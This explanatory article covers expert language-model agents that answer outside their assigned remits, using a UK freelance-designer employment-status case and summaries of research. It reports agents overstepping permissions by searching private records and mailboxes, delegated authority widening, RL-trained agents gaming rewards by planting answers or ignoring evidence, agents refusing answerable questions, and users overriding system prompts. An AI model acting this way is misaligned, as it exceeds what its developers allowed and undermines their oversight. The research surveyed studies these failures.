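# Expert language-model agents that answer outside their domain: causes, spurious disagreements and remedies

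## Expert agents, their remits and questions that cross them

An expert agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) given a narrow professional role, such as tax adviser, employment lawyer or cardiologist. Developers often use several together, sending each the questions that suit its role and combining the replies into a single answer for the user. This works least well when a question involves two roles. An agent may then drift out of its domain, presenting claims from another agent's field as its own expert answer.

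*Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypotheses that lead developers to divide work this way. A professional role may draw out knowledge the model already has, and several expert viewpoints together may solve a problem more reliably than one. Narrow roles also suit ordinary software practice, since a developer can write, test and replace them one at a time.

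### Three ways of making an expert

The easiest way to make an expert agent is with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. AG2's *Context-Aware Routing*, a worked example for programmers building multi-agent systems with the AG2 framework, contains a typical one. It begins "You are the finance specialist with deep expertise in personal finance" and then lists investments, banking, taxes, economics and a few other subjects. Five instructions on style and content follow, including one to avoid recommending specific investments. A programmer can turn the same model into a healthcare specialist by replacing a few paragraphs of text.

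In fine-tuning, the developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of text from one field, such as several thousand tax questions with good answers. This changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so the specialisation remains even when the system prompt is blank. Fine-tuning also costs more, and the developer has to repeat some of the work when the law changes.

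A third method restricts the sources an agent can search, without changing the model. A tax agent might have a search tool that returns only the tax authority's manuals, while an employment-law agent searches only tribunal decisions. Each then answers from those documents and from what the model learned in its original training. Developers can combine all three methods. However, giving an agent its own tool does not always restrict it. Each specialist in AG2's example has its own tool, but the tool only submits the finished answer and files it under "finance" or "healthcare", without limiting what the answer contains.

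Most commonly, the "experts" are one model given different prompts. AG2's four specialists (technology, finance, healthcare and general knowledge) all run on the same small OpenAI model, as does the agent that chooses between them. Xu and colleagues built all their experts on a single 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and described each expert and its responsibilities in the system prompt.

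Xu and colleagues formed panels of three agents with expertise in mathematics, finance, medicine or law, and set each panel multiple-choice questions from four subject areas of a standard test. The legal panel did best on the law questions, with 20.8% correct, compared with 19.2% for the finance panel, 18.5% for the medical panel and 18.3% for the mathematics panel. Matching panels also did best in mathematics and health, by about one and a half percentage points, but on the business questions the mathematics panel scored 65.4% and the finance panel 64.3%. Xu and colleagues take these results as support for matching experts to subjects, and in three of the four areas they are. But differences this small are also what one would expect if the legal and finance agents were the same model, with the same knowledge of law, given different prompts. The model was small and got about four in five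 law questions wrong, so the results are a weak basis for predicting what a large model would do.

### From question to final answer

In a panel of expert agents, a question first goes to a router, which chooses the experts that will receive it. The router may be another language model with its own prompt or a simpler program that looks for keywords, and it may pick one expert, several or all of them. Each chosen expert answers the question under its own system prompt, and in some designs it can also read what the other experts have written. A coordinator then combines the replies into the final answer shown to the user.

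Xu and colleagues put the combining step into a formula:

Y = F(A₁(Q, S), A₂(Q, S), …, Aₙ(Q, S))

Here Q is the question, S is the set of options, Aᵢ(Q, S) is the answer of the i-th agent, and F is the procedure, such as a majority vote or a debate, that combines the answers into the final answer Y. In the paper's experiments, the agents worked in sequence. Each read the full output of the agent just before it but only the final answers of the agents before that, which kept the text from growing too long.

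The formula gives every agent the whole of Q. That suits a multiple-choice test, where each question has one correct option and two agents who choose differently really disagree. But the formula has no term for assigning parts of Q to different agents, so a designer who wants to divide Q has to add one.

Real systems also leave steps out. AG2's example has no coordinator. The router picks one specialist, whose answer goes back to the user. The router's prompt contains more than one instruction for questions that span several fields. Under one instruction, the router should choose the specialist for the question's main subject, or ask the user to be more specific if there is no clear main subject. Elsewhere, the prompt assigns such questions to the general-knowledge specialist.

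Asking the user to clarify helps when the wording is vague. In AG2's demonstration, a user asks about "benefits", the router asks which benefits, and the user turns out to mean those of Australian citizenship. Asking helps much less when the question is clear but needs two kinds of adviser.

### Remits and four kinds of question

An agent's remit is the set of questions its developer has assigned it to answer, regardless of what it is able to answer. A tax agent built on a general-purpose model can probably write a decent paragraph about dismissal from a job or about headaches, but neither subject is in its remit.

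For an agent whose remit is UK tax, "How do we pay over the income tax that we deduct from salaries?" is an in-domain question because it lies wholly inside the remit. "How much notice must we give an employee whom we dismiss?" and "Which painkillers are safe with blood-pressure tablets?" are both out-of-domain questions. The dismissal question is adjacent, or just outside the remit, because the same client might ask it in the same meeting and the two subjects share much of their vocabulary (employee, salary, contract). The painkiller question is unrelated. A system that stops the agent answering the painkiller question may well let the dismissal question through.

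The remaining kind is the straddling question, which can be fully answered only by drawing on two or more remits. An example is "We are dismissing our bookkeeper. How much notice do we owe her, and how do we tax her final payment?" The first part falls within the remit of an employment lawyer and the second within that of a tax adviser.

These labels depend on how the developer has defined the agents' remits. The question about notice is in-domain for an employment-law agent. If the developer merged the two agents into a single "adviser to small employers", the bookkeeper question would fall within one remit. Developers do not always define remits carefully. AG2's prompt for a finance specialist lists "taxes" among its subjects, but leaves open whether the specialist should decide who counts as an employee for tax.

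### The freelance designer

Suppose a firm in Great Britain asks a panel of two agents: "Our freelance designer works mostly for us. Is she self-employed, and do we owe her paid holiday?" The tax agent's remit is income tax and National Insurance, the contributions that pay for some state benefits. The employment-law agent's remit is rights at work, including pay, leave and dismissal.

In British law, officials and courts decide a person's status separately for tax and for employment rights, so "self-employed" can refer to two facts about the designer, which the firm has treated as one.

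For tax, a person is either employed or self-employed. To tell which, HMRC, the UK tax authority, looks at the actual terms of the work. The questions in its *Employment status factsheet (ES/FS1)* include whether the person has to do the work herself, whether someone can tell her when and how to do it, whether she risks her own money, and whether she regularly works for a number of different people. If she is employed, the firm deducts tax and National Insurance from her pay. If she is self-employed, she registers with HMRC and pays them herself.

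For rights at work there are three main possibilities. In *Employment status and employment rights*, its guidance for HR and legal professionals, the government describes an employee, who has the most rights, a self-employed person, who has very few, and between them a "worker". Lawyers call this middle category a "limb (b) worker", after part (b) of a definition in the Employment Rights Act 1996. The designer belongs to it if she meets three conditions:

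- She has a contract, written or oral, to do work for the firm, and it is not a contract of employment.
- She must do the work personally, with at most a limited right to send a substitute.
- The firm is not simply a client or customer of a business that she runs.

Workers and employees have a right to paid holiday from their first day. *Holiday pay and entitlement reforms from 1 January 2024* gives the legal minimum as 5.6 weeks a year. A genuinely self-employed designer has no such right. Calling her "freelance" does not determine her status, because legislation does not define the word and a freelancer may be an employee, a worker or self-employed. The firm cannot make her self-employed by writing the term into her contract if the working relationship is in fact something else.

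| | Tax | Rights at work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible statuses | Employed; self-employed | Employee; worker; self-employed |
| Who can rule on a dispute | Tax tribunal and courts | Employment tribunal and courts |
| What it decides for the firm | Whether to deduct tax and National Insurance from her pay | Whether it owes her paid holiday, among other things |
| Agent with the remit | Tax agent | Employment-law agent |

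The government describes the two systems as "not interchangeable". Its guide, *Employment status*, warns that HMRC may regard someone as self-employed even if they have a different status in employment law, and advises employers to check both. *Types of employment status*, from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, gives the same warning. So the designer can be self-employed for tax but a worker for employment rights, in which case the firm owes her paid holiday.

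This is a common position. According to LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, cycle couriers and Uber drivers are usually self-employed for tax, yet courts have found them to be workers in employment law. The best-known case concerns Mr Smith, a plumber who worked for the London firm Pimlico Plumbers from 2005 to 2011. He filed his tax returns as self-employed, was registered for VAT and could turn jobs down, according to *Supreme Court confirms that self employed plumber was a worker*, by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Supreme Court still upheld the finding that he was a worker. The tax commentator Bill Dodwell (2018) concluded from the ruling that tax treatment and a worker's rights need separate assessments.

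The official example closest to the designer's position concerns a surgeon and appears in *Employment status and rights*, the government's checklist for employers. The surgeon usually spends one day a week at a cosmetic surgery practice, has negotiated a day rate and runs other businesses, all of which might suggest self-employment. But the surgeon cannot send a substitute, and the practice controls when and where the work happens. The government considers this surgeon probably a worker.

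The two systems share some of their evidence. HMRC notes that the case-law tests for employment status apply equally in employment law, and both sets of guidance cover control and who must do the work. The government's general guide also includes tax status as one of several signs of whether a person is self-employed for the purposes of employment rights. An employment-law agent may therefore have a good reason to ask how the designer pays her tax, but it would be wrong to treat the answer as decisive.

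The rules on employment rights may change. *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a consultation open from 14 October 2026 to 8 January 2027, seeks views on reforming employment status. The law firm VWV reports in *Government Consults On Worker Status Reform And Substitution Clauses* (2026) that ministers propose to give more weight to the hiring firm's control and to presume in some tribunal claims that a person is a worker. The consultation does not affect tax status or the law now in force. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, reports in *Government Consults On Employment Status* (2026) that the plans would keep the three categories for rights and the two for tax, so a designer could still have one status for tax and another for holiday pay.

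A full reply to the firm thus has three parts. The tax agent can assess whether the designer is self-employed for tax. The employment-law agent can assess whether she is an employee, a worker or self-employed for employment rights, and from that whether the firm owes her holiday. Both agents need more information. That she works "mostly for us" counts somewhat against self-employment in both systems but doesn't settle the question in either. The firm has not said whether she may send someone else, who sets her hours and her price, or whether she looks for other clients. She could be a worker under her contract with this firm and self-employed when she works for other clients.

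## What counts as drifting out of domain

Suppose the tax agent answers the firm's question about its freelance designer like this: "She is self-employed, so you don't owe her paid holiday." If the facts bear it out, the first half is a proper answer from a tax agent. The second half is a claim about employment law, and a bad one, because self-employment for tax doesn't settle anyone's rights at work. The agent has drifted out of its domain. Out-of-domain drift occurs when a claim meets three conditions:

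1. The claim belongs to another remit, meaning that it answers a question outside the agent's own.
2. The agent asserts it as its own expert answer.
3. Nothing in the agent's instructions licenses it.

The definition applies to individual claims, since one sentence can make one claim inside an agent's remit and another outside it. An agent can also drift into a domain that no other agent covers, as when a tax agent recommends a painkiller and the developer never built a medical agent.

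### Human experts outside their fields

Human experts stray in a similar way. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. Its first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers found no such effect in their studies, and Pauling accused them of fraud.

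Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, much like a remit. An expert has enough relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill or both.

Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is common and happens mostly over what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Hybridized questions are similar to straddling questions, but Ballantyne doubts that they can always be split, as the bookkeeper question from earlier can. Even if a metaphysician declines to say whether humans are free and answers only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, experiments on people's intuitions and work on the nature of scientific laws bear on that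 narrower question too. The designer question falls in between, since its two parts depend on some of the same facts.

Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. He examines three defences and finds that they seldom work. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is reasonable to say of astrology but hard for an outsider to establish about a serious discipline. The second is that the trespasser already has conclusive evidence, but then it is puzzling that the debate goes on. The third is that skills carry over between fields, which Ballantyne tests against psychological research. In one study, historians interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington better than school pupils did, but specialists in American history did better than other historians. In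 another, about three-quarters of pupils gave a number when they were told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was.

He concludes that experts should usually either learn the second field or give confident answers only to questions that fall wholly within their own. They can also get what he calls an easement by having a colleague from the other field test their answer. Agents that read one another's replies could in principle test each other's answers in this way, though an agent may just repeat what it has read.

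Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, argues that experts have good reason to cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of crossing, and asks who gets to assign intellectual territory. In a panel of agents, the developer assigns it, whether well or badly.

Agents also differ from human experts in a more important way. Pauling knew less about cancer than a cancer specialist did, but a tax agent and an employment-law agent that run on one model with different prompts have the same training, and so roughly the same evidence and skills in both fields. The small gaps between the panels that Xu and colleagues tested are consistent with this. Such an employment-law agent is therefore hardly better equipped than the tax agent to discuss holiday pay.

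Ballantyne's argument is somewhat stronger when the agents differ in more than their prompts. If only the employment-law agent can search tribunal decisions, the tax agent has the skills to answer employment questions but lacks the evidence, which is a position Ballantyne describes. Fine-tuning on legal questions may also give the employment-law agent better skills. But where the agents differ only in their prompts, drift is a fault because of how the rest of the system treats the answer, not because the agent is ignorant. A coordinator that receives one view on holiday pay from "the tax expert" and another from "the employment expert" may treat them as two specialist opinions, when the developer asked for only one. The three conditions therefore refer to an agent's remit and not to its competence.

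### Four hard cases

An answer outside an agent's domain is drift even if it is correct. If the tax agent had written that the designer is probably a worker and has a right to paid holiday, that would be drift, though it could well be true. A developer may decide that drift of this sort does no harm. But if only false claims counted, an employment lawyer would have to check every answer before anyone could say whether an agent had left its domain, and the coordinator could never detect drift because it has no answer key.

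**A flagged aside.** An agent might say, "Ask the employment lawyer, but you don't owe her any holiday." It has disclaimed expertise, so the second condition seems not to hold. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses don't avoid trespassing merely by saying they aren't speaking as experts. There is a similar reason to be strict with agents, since an aside about holiday from AG2's finance specialist would still go out under the label "finance". A flagged verdict should therefore count as drift, unless the coordinator reliably reads the flag and discards the verdict.

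An agent that mentions a question outside its domain without answering it has not drifted. A tax agent that says "Her tax status doesn't settle whether you owe her holiday, so ask the employment lawyer" is telling the firm where the tax answer stops. Ballantyne makes a similar distinction for people, who may look into another field's questions without holding confident opinions on them.

**Background knowledge.** A tax agent has to mention notice to explain how to tax the bookkeeper's final payment, but it can leave the length of the notice open: "If she works a month's notice, deduct income tax from that month's pay as usual." Ballantyne treats such conditional claims as part of the expert's own field, and they are equally harmless here because the agent answers only the tax question. It would drift if it told the firm that she was entitled to three months' notice and based the calculation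 on that. Both agents can also ask about facts they both need, such as whether the designer can send a substitute, without drifting.

**An urgent warning.** A user tells the tax agent, "I've just swallowed a whole packet of painkillers by mistake. Can I still file my return tomorrow?" The agent tells the user to call the emergency services. This is medical advice, and it reaches the user as part of the agent's answer, but it does not count as drifting because of the third condition. No sensible developer of a tax agent would mean to forbid such a warning, and the company that made the model may have rules on emergencies that outrank the developer's prompt. The licence covers only the warning, so the agent would be drifting if it went on to suggest a safe dose for next week.

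### Other failures called drift

Researchers also use "drift" for several other failures of language-model agents, none of which requires the agent to make a claim outside its domain.

Role drift, the broadest of these terms, occurs when an agent takes over another agent's function. If an agent assigned to check tax plans begins to write them, its role has changed but its subject is still tax. Persona drift is a change in character or manner. A tax agent told to sound formal and cautious might be joking and flattering the user after thirty messages, while still talking only about tax. Hallucination is the invention of facts. A tax agent that cites a nonexistent section of a tax Act has hallucinated within its domain, whereas the correct answer about the designer's holiday was outside the agent's domain but not a hallucination.

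Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, study goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal crowds out the overall task. In their example, a search agent must identify an actress and then find out something else about her. It identifies her on the first search, then runs three more searches on the same film. They also describe a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. This is nearly the reverse of role drift, because the verifier pursues its own role at the expense of the task.

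Problem drift happens in debates, where several agents discuss a question over many rounds and their answer gets worse. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, measure it by comparing each round's answer with the one before:

FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁾, y) − M(ŷ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, y)

Here y is the known correct answer, ŷ⁽ʳ⁾ is the group's answer after round r, and M scores the match between them from 0 to 1. A debate has problem drift if these differences sum to less than zero over the rounds in question. Becker and colleagues had three agents with different expert personas debate for seven rounds. Between the first round and the last, answers got worse in 4.7% of algebra debates and 69.9% of translation debates. In one debate, an agent in the role of an English instructor introduced a logical error and the others agreed with it.

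The formula depends only on the group's answer. An agent that answered outside its domain and happened to be right would improve the score, and a panel whose members all kept to their domains could still reach a wrong answer through discussion.

Authorization drift concerns what an agent does with its tools. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox. The email itself may contain nothing improper. The tax agent, by contrast, needs no tools to give its opinion on holiday pay.

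Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks that could each be completed by a permitted route but also offered a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. Among the 13 models they tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Most of this was avoidable, since 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping. The tasks were a stress test, so the rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

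*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a related idea, constraint drift, as the gradual weakening of a safety rule while agents work. In one form, delegated authority widens, as when an agent with permission only to read files ends up editing the settings of a live system. Constraint drift can happen only where someone has set a constraint, whereas agents often leave their domain because nobody has told them where its boundary is.

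### When the role is silent

This makes the third condition the hardest to apply. The instruction "You are the finance specialist" gives the agent a subject without ruling out others, so it is unclear whether the agent may write a paragraph on employment law.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a published set of rules for how its models should treat instructions. The first version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), separated rules that nobody else could override from defaults that developers and users could change. In that version, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the platform (OpenAI itself) has the highest authority, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey developers and users except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer reply. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the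 "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

OpenAI has revised the text twice since August 2026. In August it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the whole document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The revision also clarifies how the model should understand intent and use its judgement in unfamiliar situations, according to the company announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

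If a tax agent's prompt doesn't mention employment law, the order of authority favours answering an employment-law question, because the user has asked and the prompt doesn't explicitly forbid it. It is harder to establish what the developer intended, since two developers could write identical prompts and want different things. One who offers small firms a single tax chatbot might be glad for it to say something useful about notice periods, while one who has put the same chatbot beside an employment-law agent presumably wants it to leave that topic alone.

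On a strict reading, an agent may answer only questions in its role's stated subject, even if the role doesn't explicitly exclude others. This suits a panel, where narrow roles divide the work and an agent can leave questions outside its subject to another agent. Cao and colleagues take a similar approach to tools, letting "implicit professional norms" help set an agent's boundary, so an action can be a violation even if no instruction mentioned it.

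But no list of subjects is complete. For example, a prompt that lists "income tax and National Insurance" omits student-loan repayments, which British employers deduct through the payroll along with income tax. On the strict reading, a tax agent that explained this deduction would be drifting, which seems absurd. A strict standard also makes agents that do very little look good. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs but completed only 27% successfully. Agents under tight limits may likewise refuse questions they should answer, which is over-restriction.

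Under the generous reading, an agent may do whatever the developer has not addressed but would probably welcome. This handles the student loan sensibly and lets users benefit from what a general-purpose model knows outside its assigned domain. Watson's more permissive view of human experts also supports this reading, perhaps more strongly than it does for humans, since the model may know the neighbouring field as well as its own. But a client would welcome an answer to almost any adjacent question. If that is enough to permit an answer, the tax agent's remark about holiday pay no longer counts as drift, and neither does most of what leads agents in a panel to contradict one another.

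The better test is whether another agent can answer. If an employment-law agent is handling the same question, a tax agent whose instructions don't mention employment law should leave that subject alone. If no other agent covers a matter, the tax agent may address it when it is closely connected with its own subject, as student-loan deductions are with payroll tax. Unrelated matters, such as painkillers, are out of domain whether or not another agent covers them. This test allows more in a system like AG2's, where only one specialist replies, than in a full panel, because a strict specialist would leave part of a question that spans several domains unanswered.

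An agent can apply the test itself only if it has information about the other experts it works with. If two tax agents have the same prompt, but one works alone and the other works beside an employment lawyer, neither may be able to tell which situation it is in. A person who has the list of each expert's assigned subjects can still judge which agent has drifted.

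## Why an expert role does not stop a model answering

Giving a model the role of tax adviser only makes some replies more likely than others. The model still has all its knowledge of employment law.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the text so far, and draws the next token from those probabilities. That text includes the system prompt. The prompt "You are a tax adviser" makes words about tax more likely and may also make the reply "ask an employment lawyer" more likely, but it cannot reduce the probability of any other reply to zero.

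### How far a role shifts the odds

To measure what a role contributes, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, run the same model with the role prompt and again with a neutral prompt that leaves the role out. The role's effect on a token is the difference between the two log probabilities:

u(v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

Here v is a possible next token and h is the text written so far. If u(v) is positive, the role makes the token more likely. The formula is equivalent to p(v | h, role prompt) = p(v | h, neutral prompt) × e^u(v), so the role multiplies a probability the model already had. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on its neutral behaviour as well as its role.

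Suppose the firm asks the tax agent about the designer's holiday, and the agent can either answer or refer the firm to the employment lawyer. If the odds under a neutral prompt are 9 to 1 in favour of answering, the log odds of a referral are ln(1/9), or about −2.2. A role prompt that adds 2 raises them to −0.2, a probability of about 45%. The agent still answers more often than not, even though the prompt has multiplied the odds of a referral by more than seven. To produce referrals in 90% of cases, the prompt would have to add about 4.4, bringing the log odds to +2.2 and multiplying the odds by 81.

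These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer who tests a prompt on one out-of-domain question can't assume it will work on the next. If another question starts at 99 to 1 in favour of answering, the same addition of 4.4 yields only about 45% referrals.

### Characters who repeat what they cannot know

Role-playing games can test whether a model holds back knowledge that its role should not have. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model understands the Spanish, but it should reply as someone who doesn't.

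Zhang wrote 480 such scenes, each with a twin in which the hidden fact is different. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracts the rate at which replies mention the twin's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, characters revealed what was said in a language they didn't know at a net rate of 67 percentage points, and what was said out of their hearing at a net rate of 72.

Most of the models could state the limit correctly when Zhang asked them separately. In the language scenes, ten of the 11 models were right at least 87% of the time, yet the net rate was still 68 points in the scenes they got right. One character said that it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered the net rate by 33 points on average, but the rate stayed between 39 and 69 points for six models.

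Zhang also asked the models to narrate the scenes instead of playing the character. As narrators, they scored 95 points for stating the hidden content with unknown languages and 97 with unheard speech. In role-play on the same prompts, they scored 82 and 87, so they withheld only a small part of the content available to them when playing the character.

Newer proprietary models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main conditions. So a model can have knowledge and not use it in a role. But this sometimes depended on how Zhang wrote and arranged the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, scene layout and question together, and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 when Zhang changed only the layout.

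*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in imitating people with less education, since a persona does not make a model "unknow" what it has learned. An expert agent has an easier task than Zhang's characters, because it can leave an employment law question to someone else without pretending to be ignorant of the subject. But its leak is harder to prevent. Zhang eliminated the leak by removing the hidden content from the model's input, whereas a developer can't remove employment law from a model that learned it in training.

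### Training on the final answer

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker examine how further training can cause a model to abandon its role. They built two small systems, each with several models in different roles, and trained them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded attempts. They rewarded only correct final answers. In both systems, accuracy rose while a model stopped doing its assigned job, which is the role drift defined earlier.

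One system paired a decomposer, a model with 7 billion parameters, with a solver that had only half a billion. The decomposer received a question and some supporting passages and split the question into simpler ones, which the solver answered in order. For example, to find the population of the country where Mount Everest is located, the decomposer should first write a question about which country that is, then one about the population of "#1", which stands for the solver's first answer. Its prompt included an instruction not to write "Nepal" in place of "#1".

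Over ten rounds of training, the share of sub-questions that gave away an answer rose from 0.14 to 0.60, with much of the rise coming suddenly after the fourth round. The solver often could not answer an abstract sub-question but could copy an answer written into it, so writing answers into sub-questions earned more reward. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.55.

The other system had a reader that answered yes-or-no questions from a retrieved Wikipedia passage. To test whether the reader used the passage, the researchers altered it to imply the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada, so the reader should have answered no if it was following the passage. After reinforcement learning, the reader's accuracy on altered passages fell from 0.86 to 0.54 according to the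 paper's main text, or 0.589 according to its results table. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored 0.506. During training, the passages were sometimes wrong, so answering from memory was often the safer way to earn the reward.

The role prompts were weak from the start. Before any training, the decomposer's basic model gave away answers in 21% of sub-questions under the neutral prompt and 13% under the role prompt, a change of about 0.6 in log odds. The "neutral" prompt still described the model as a question decomposer, so the difference came from the role prompt's extra instructions, which included a ban on naming the answer and an example of a good and a bad sub-question. For the reader, the role prompt raised accuracy on altered passages from 58% to 66%, or about 0.3 in log odds. Both changes are far smaller than the shift of 2 in the invented example, although the comparison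 is rough because they describe whole outputs rather than single tokens.

### Role Anchor and its price

The researchers then added a penalty, called Role Anchor, for changing the effect of the role prompt during training:

L = average of (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))²

The average runs over positions in the text and over the five likeliest tokens at each position. The value ū_now(v) is the role's effect on a token in the model being trained, and ū_before(v) is its effect in a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The bar means the researchers first subtract the mean effect across the five tokens, because adding the same amount to every token's log probability does not change the model's choices. Training maximises the reward minus λL, so a larger λ strengthens the penalty. The model may change its predictions as it improves at the task, as long as the role prompt keeps shifting them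 in the same directions by similar amounts.

| Result after training | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer system: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer: sub-questions that give away an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Reader system: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader: accuracy on altered passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader: accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |

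With the penalty, the decomposer system's accuracy rose by 0.057 instead of 0.310. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker calculate that the penalty removed 86% of the gain, averaged over three training runs, with a spread of 19 percentage points. They conclude that most of the apparent learning came from the decomposer doing the solver's work.

That may be somewhat too strong, since a penalty can also obstruct legitimate learning. To check, the researchers compared the changes that each round of training made to the model. With the penalty, the changes no longer pointed in the direction associated with planting answers, but successive changes to the decomposer also had almost no direction in common. The researchers take this to mean that little legitimate learning was left to do, though the result would look the same if the penalty had obstructed that learning.

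The reader system's accuracy fell much less, by 0.067. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, its accuracy was 0.41 with a weaker penalty and 0.34 with none. However, readers trained without a penalty scored 0.447 in the main experiment, so the improvement may only be variation between runs.

The experiments show that rewarding only the final answer can weaken a role. Neither system contained subject experts, but the same incentive would exist in a panel trained on the correctness of its combined answer. A tax agent that correctly told the firm it owed the designer holiday pay would earn the same reward as an employment-law agent that did so. That incentive can't explain drift in a panel like AG2's, which uses prompts with a ready-made model and never trains the agents together. Role Anchor also wouldn't make a weak prompt stronger. If "You are a tax adviser" barely discouraged answers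 about employment law before training, the penalty would preserve that small effect.

### Conflicting instructions

Drift could also occur because the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which is whether a model carries out an instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which is whose instruction takes priority when two sources conflict. A model can be good at following instructions and still obey the wrong source.

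Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as starting a reply with "Hello" or with "Greetings". When given only one instruction, every model obeyed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one and the user's message contained the other, the models followed the system prompt 10% to 96% of the time.

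As a control, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of placing an instruction in the system prompt. Gemma-4-31B followed the instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than in the control, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. The position made almost no difference for two other models.

The researchers also studied the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system prompt least often when it conflicted with the user. They could predict with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow by using its activity just before it began to write, compared with 80% by using only the type of conflict and its wording. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to that activity as the model wrote raised the share of sound replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of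 the conflicts.

Why models side with the user is less clear. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) attributes such failures to models' tendency to treat all parts of the input equally. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists three possibilities: the model misses one of the conflicting instructions, notices both but misjudges which has priority, or reasons correctly but then writes an answer that doesn't comply.

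Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnose, Localize, Align* that agents working in teams keep to their roles less well when system and user instructions conflict. Their test material includes cases in which the system prompt tells an agent to stay within its role and its knowledge, while the user tells it to act as a different expert. But their main results compare agents before and after extra training, so they don't show how much harm a conflict does.

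Experiments show that users can override a system prompt, but the instructions tested concerned format and style. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose these because a program can check them, and leave open whether other kinds of conflict work the same way. The explanation remains a conjecture for limits on subject matter. It also doesn't fit the simplest questions that straddle domains. If the prompt says only "You are a tax adviser", a firm that asks about holiday pay doesn't contradict it. A conflict arises once the developer adds "Answer only questions about tax". The wide variation between models suggests that this sentence may work well in one and hardly at all in another.

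### Imitating the other agent

Agents that read each other's messages may start to sound alike. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echoing*, using conversations between a customer agent and a seller agent about hotel bookings, car purchases or business supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, goals and tools, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers tried 22 model configurations as the customer and three as the seller, running each set-up at least ten times, for more than 2,500 conversations in all.

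A conversation counted as echoing if an agent abandoned its identity and took on its partner's. In one hotel booking, the customer agent accepted a price of $140, then told the hotel agent that the room was confirmed and the hotel looked forward to welcoming its guest. In a car sale, the customer agent offered to include a backup camera, and the sales agent accepted.

Echoing rates varied by model and setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in all three commercial settings, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply purchasing to 58% in car sales. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning brought no further improvement. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a developer who checked only for completion would miss most of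 the echoing.

GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 91% of a sample of 150. The rates still depend on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

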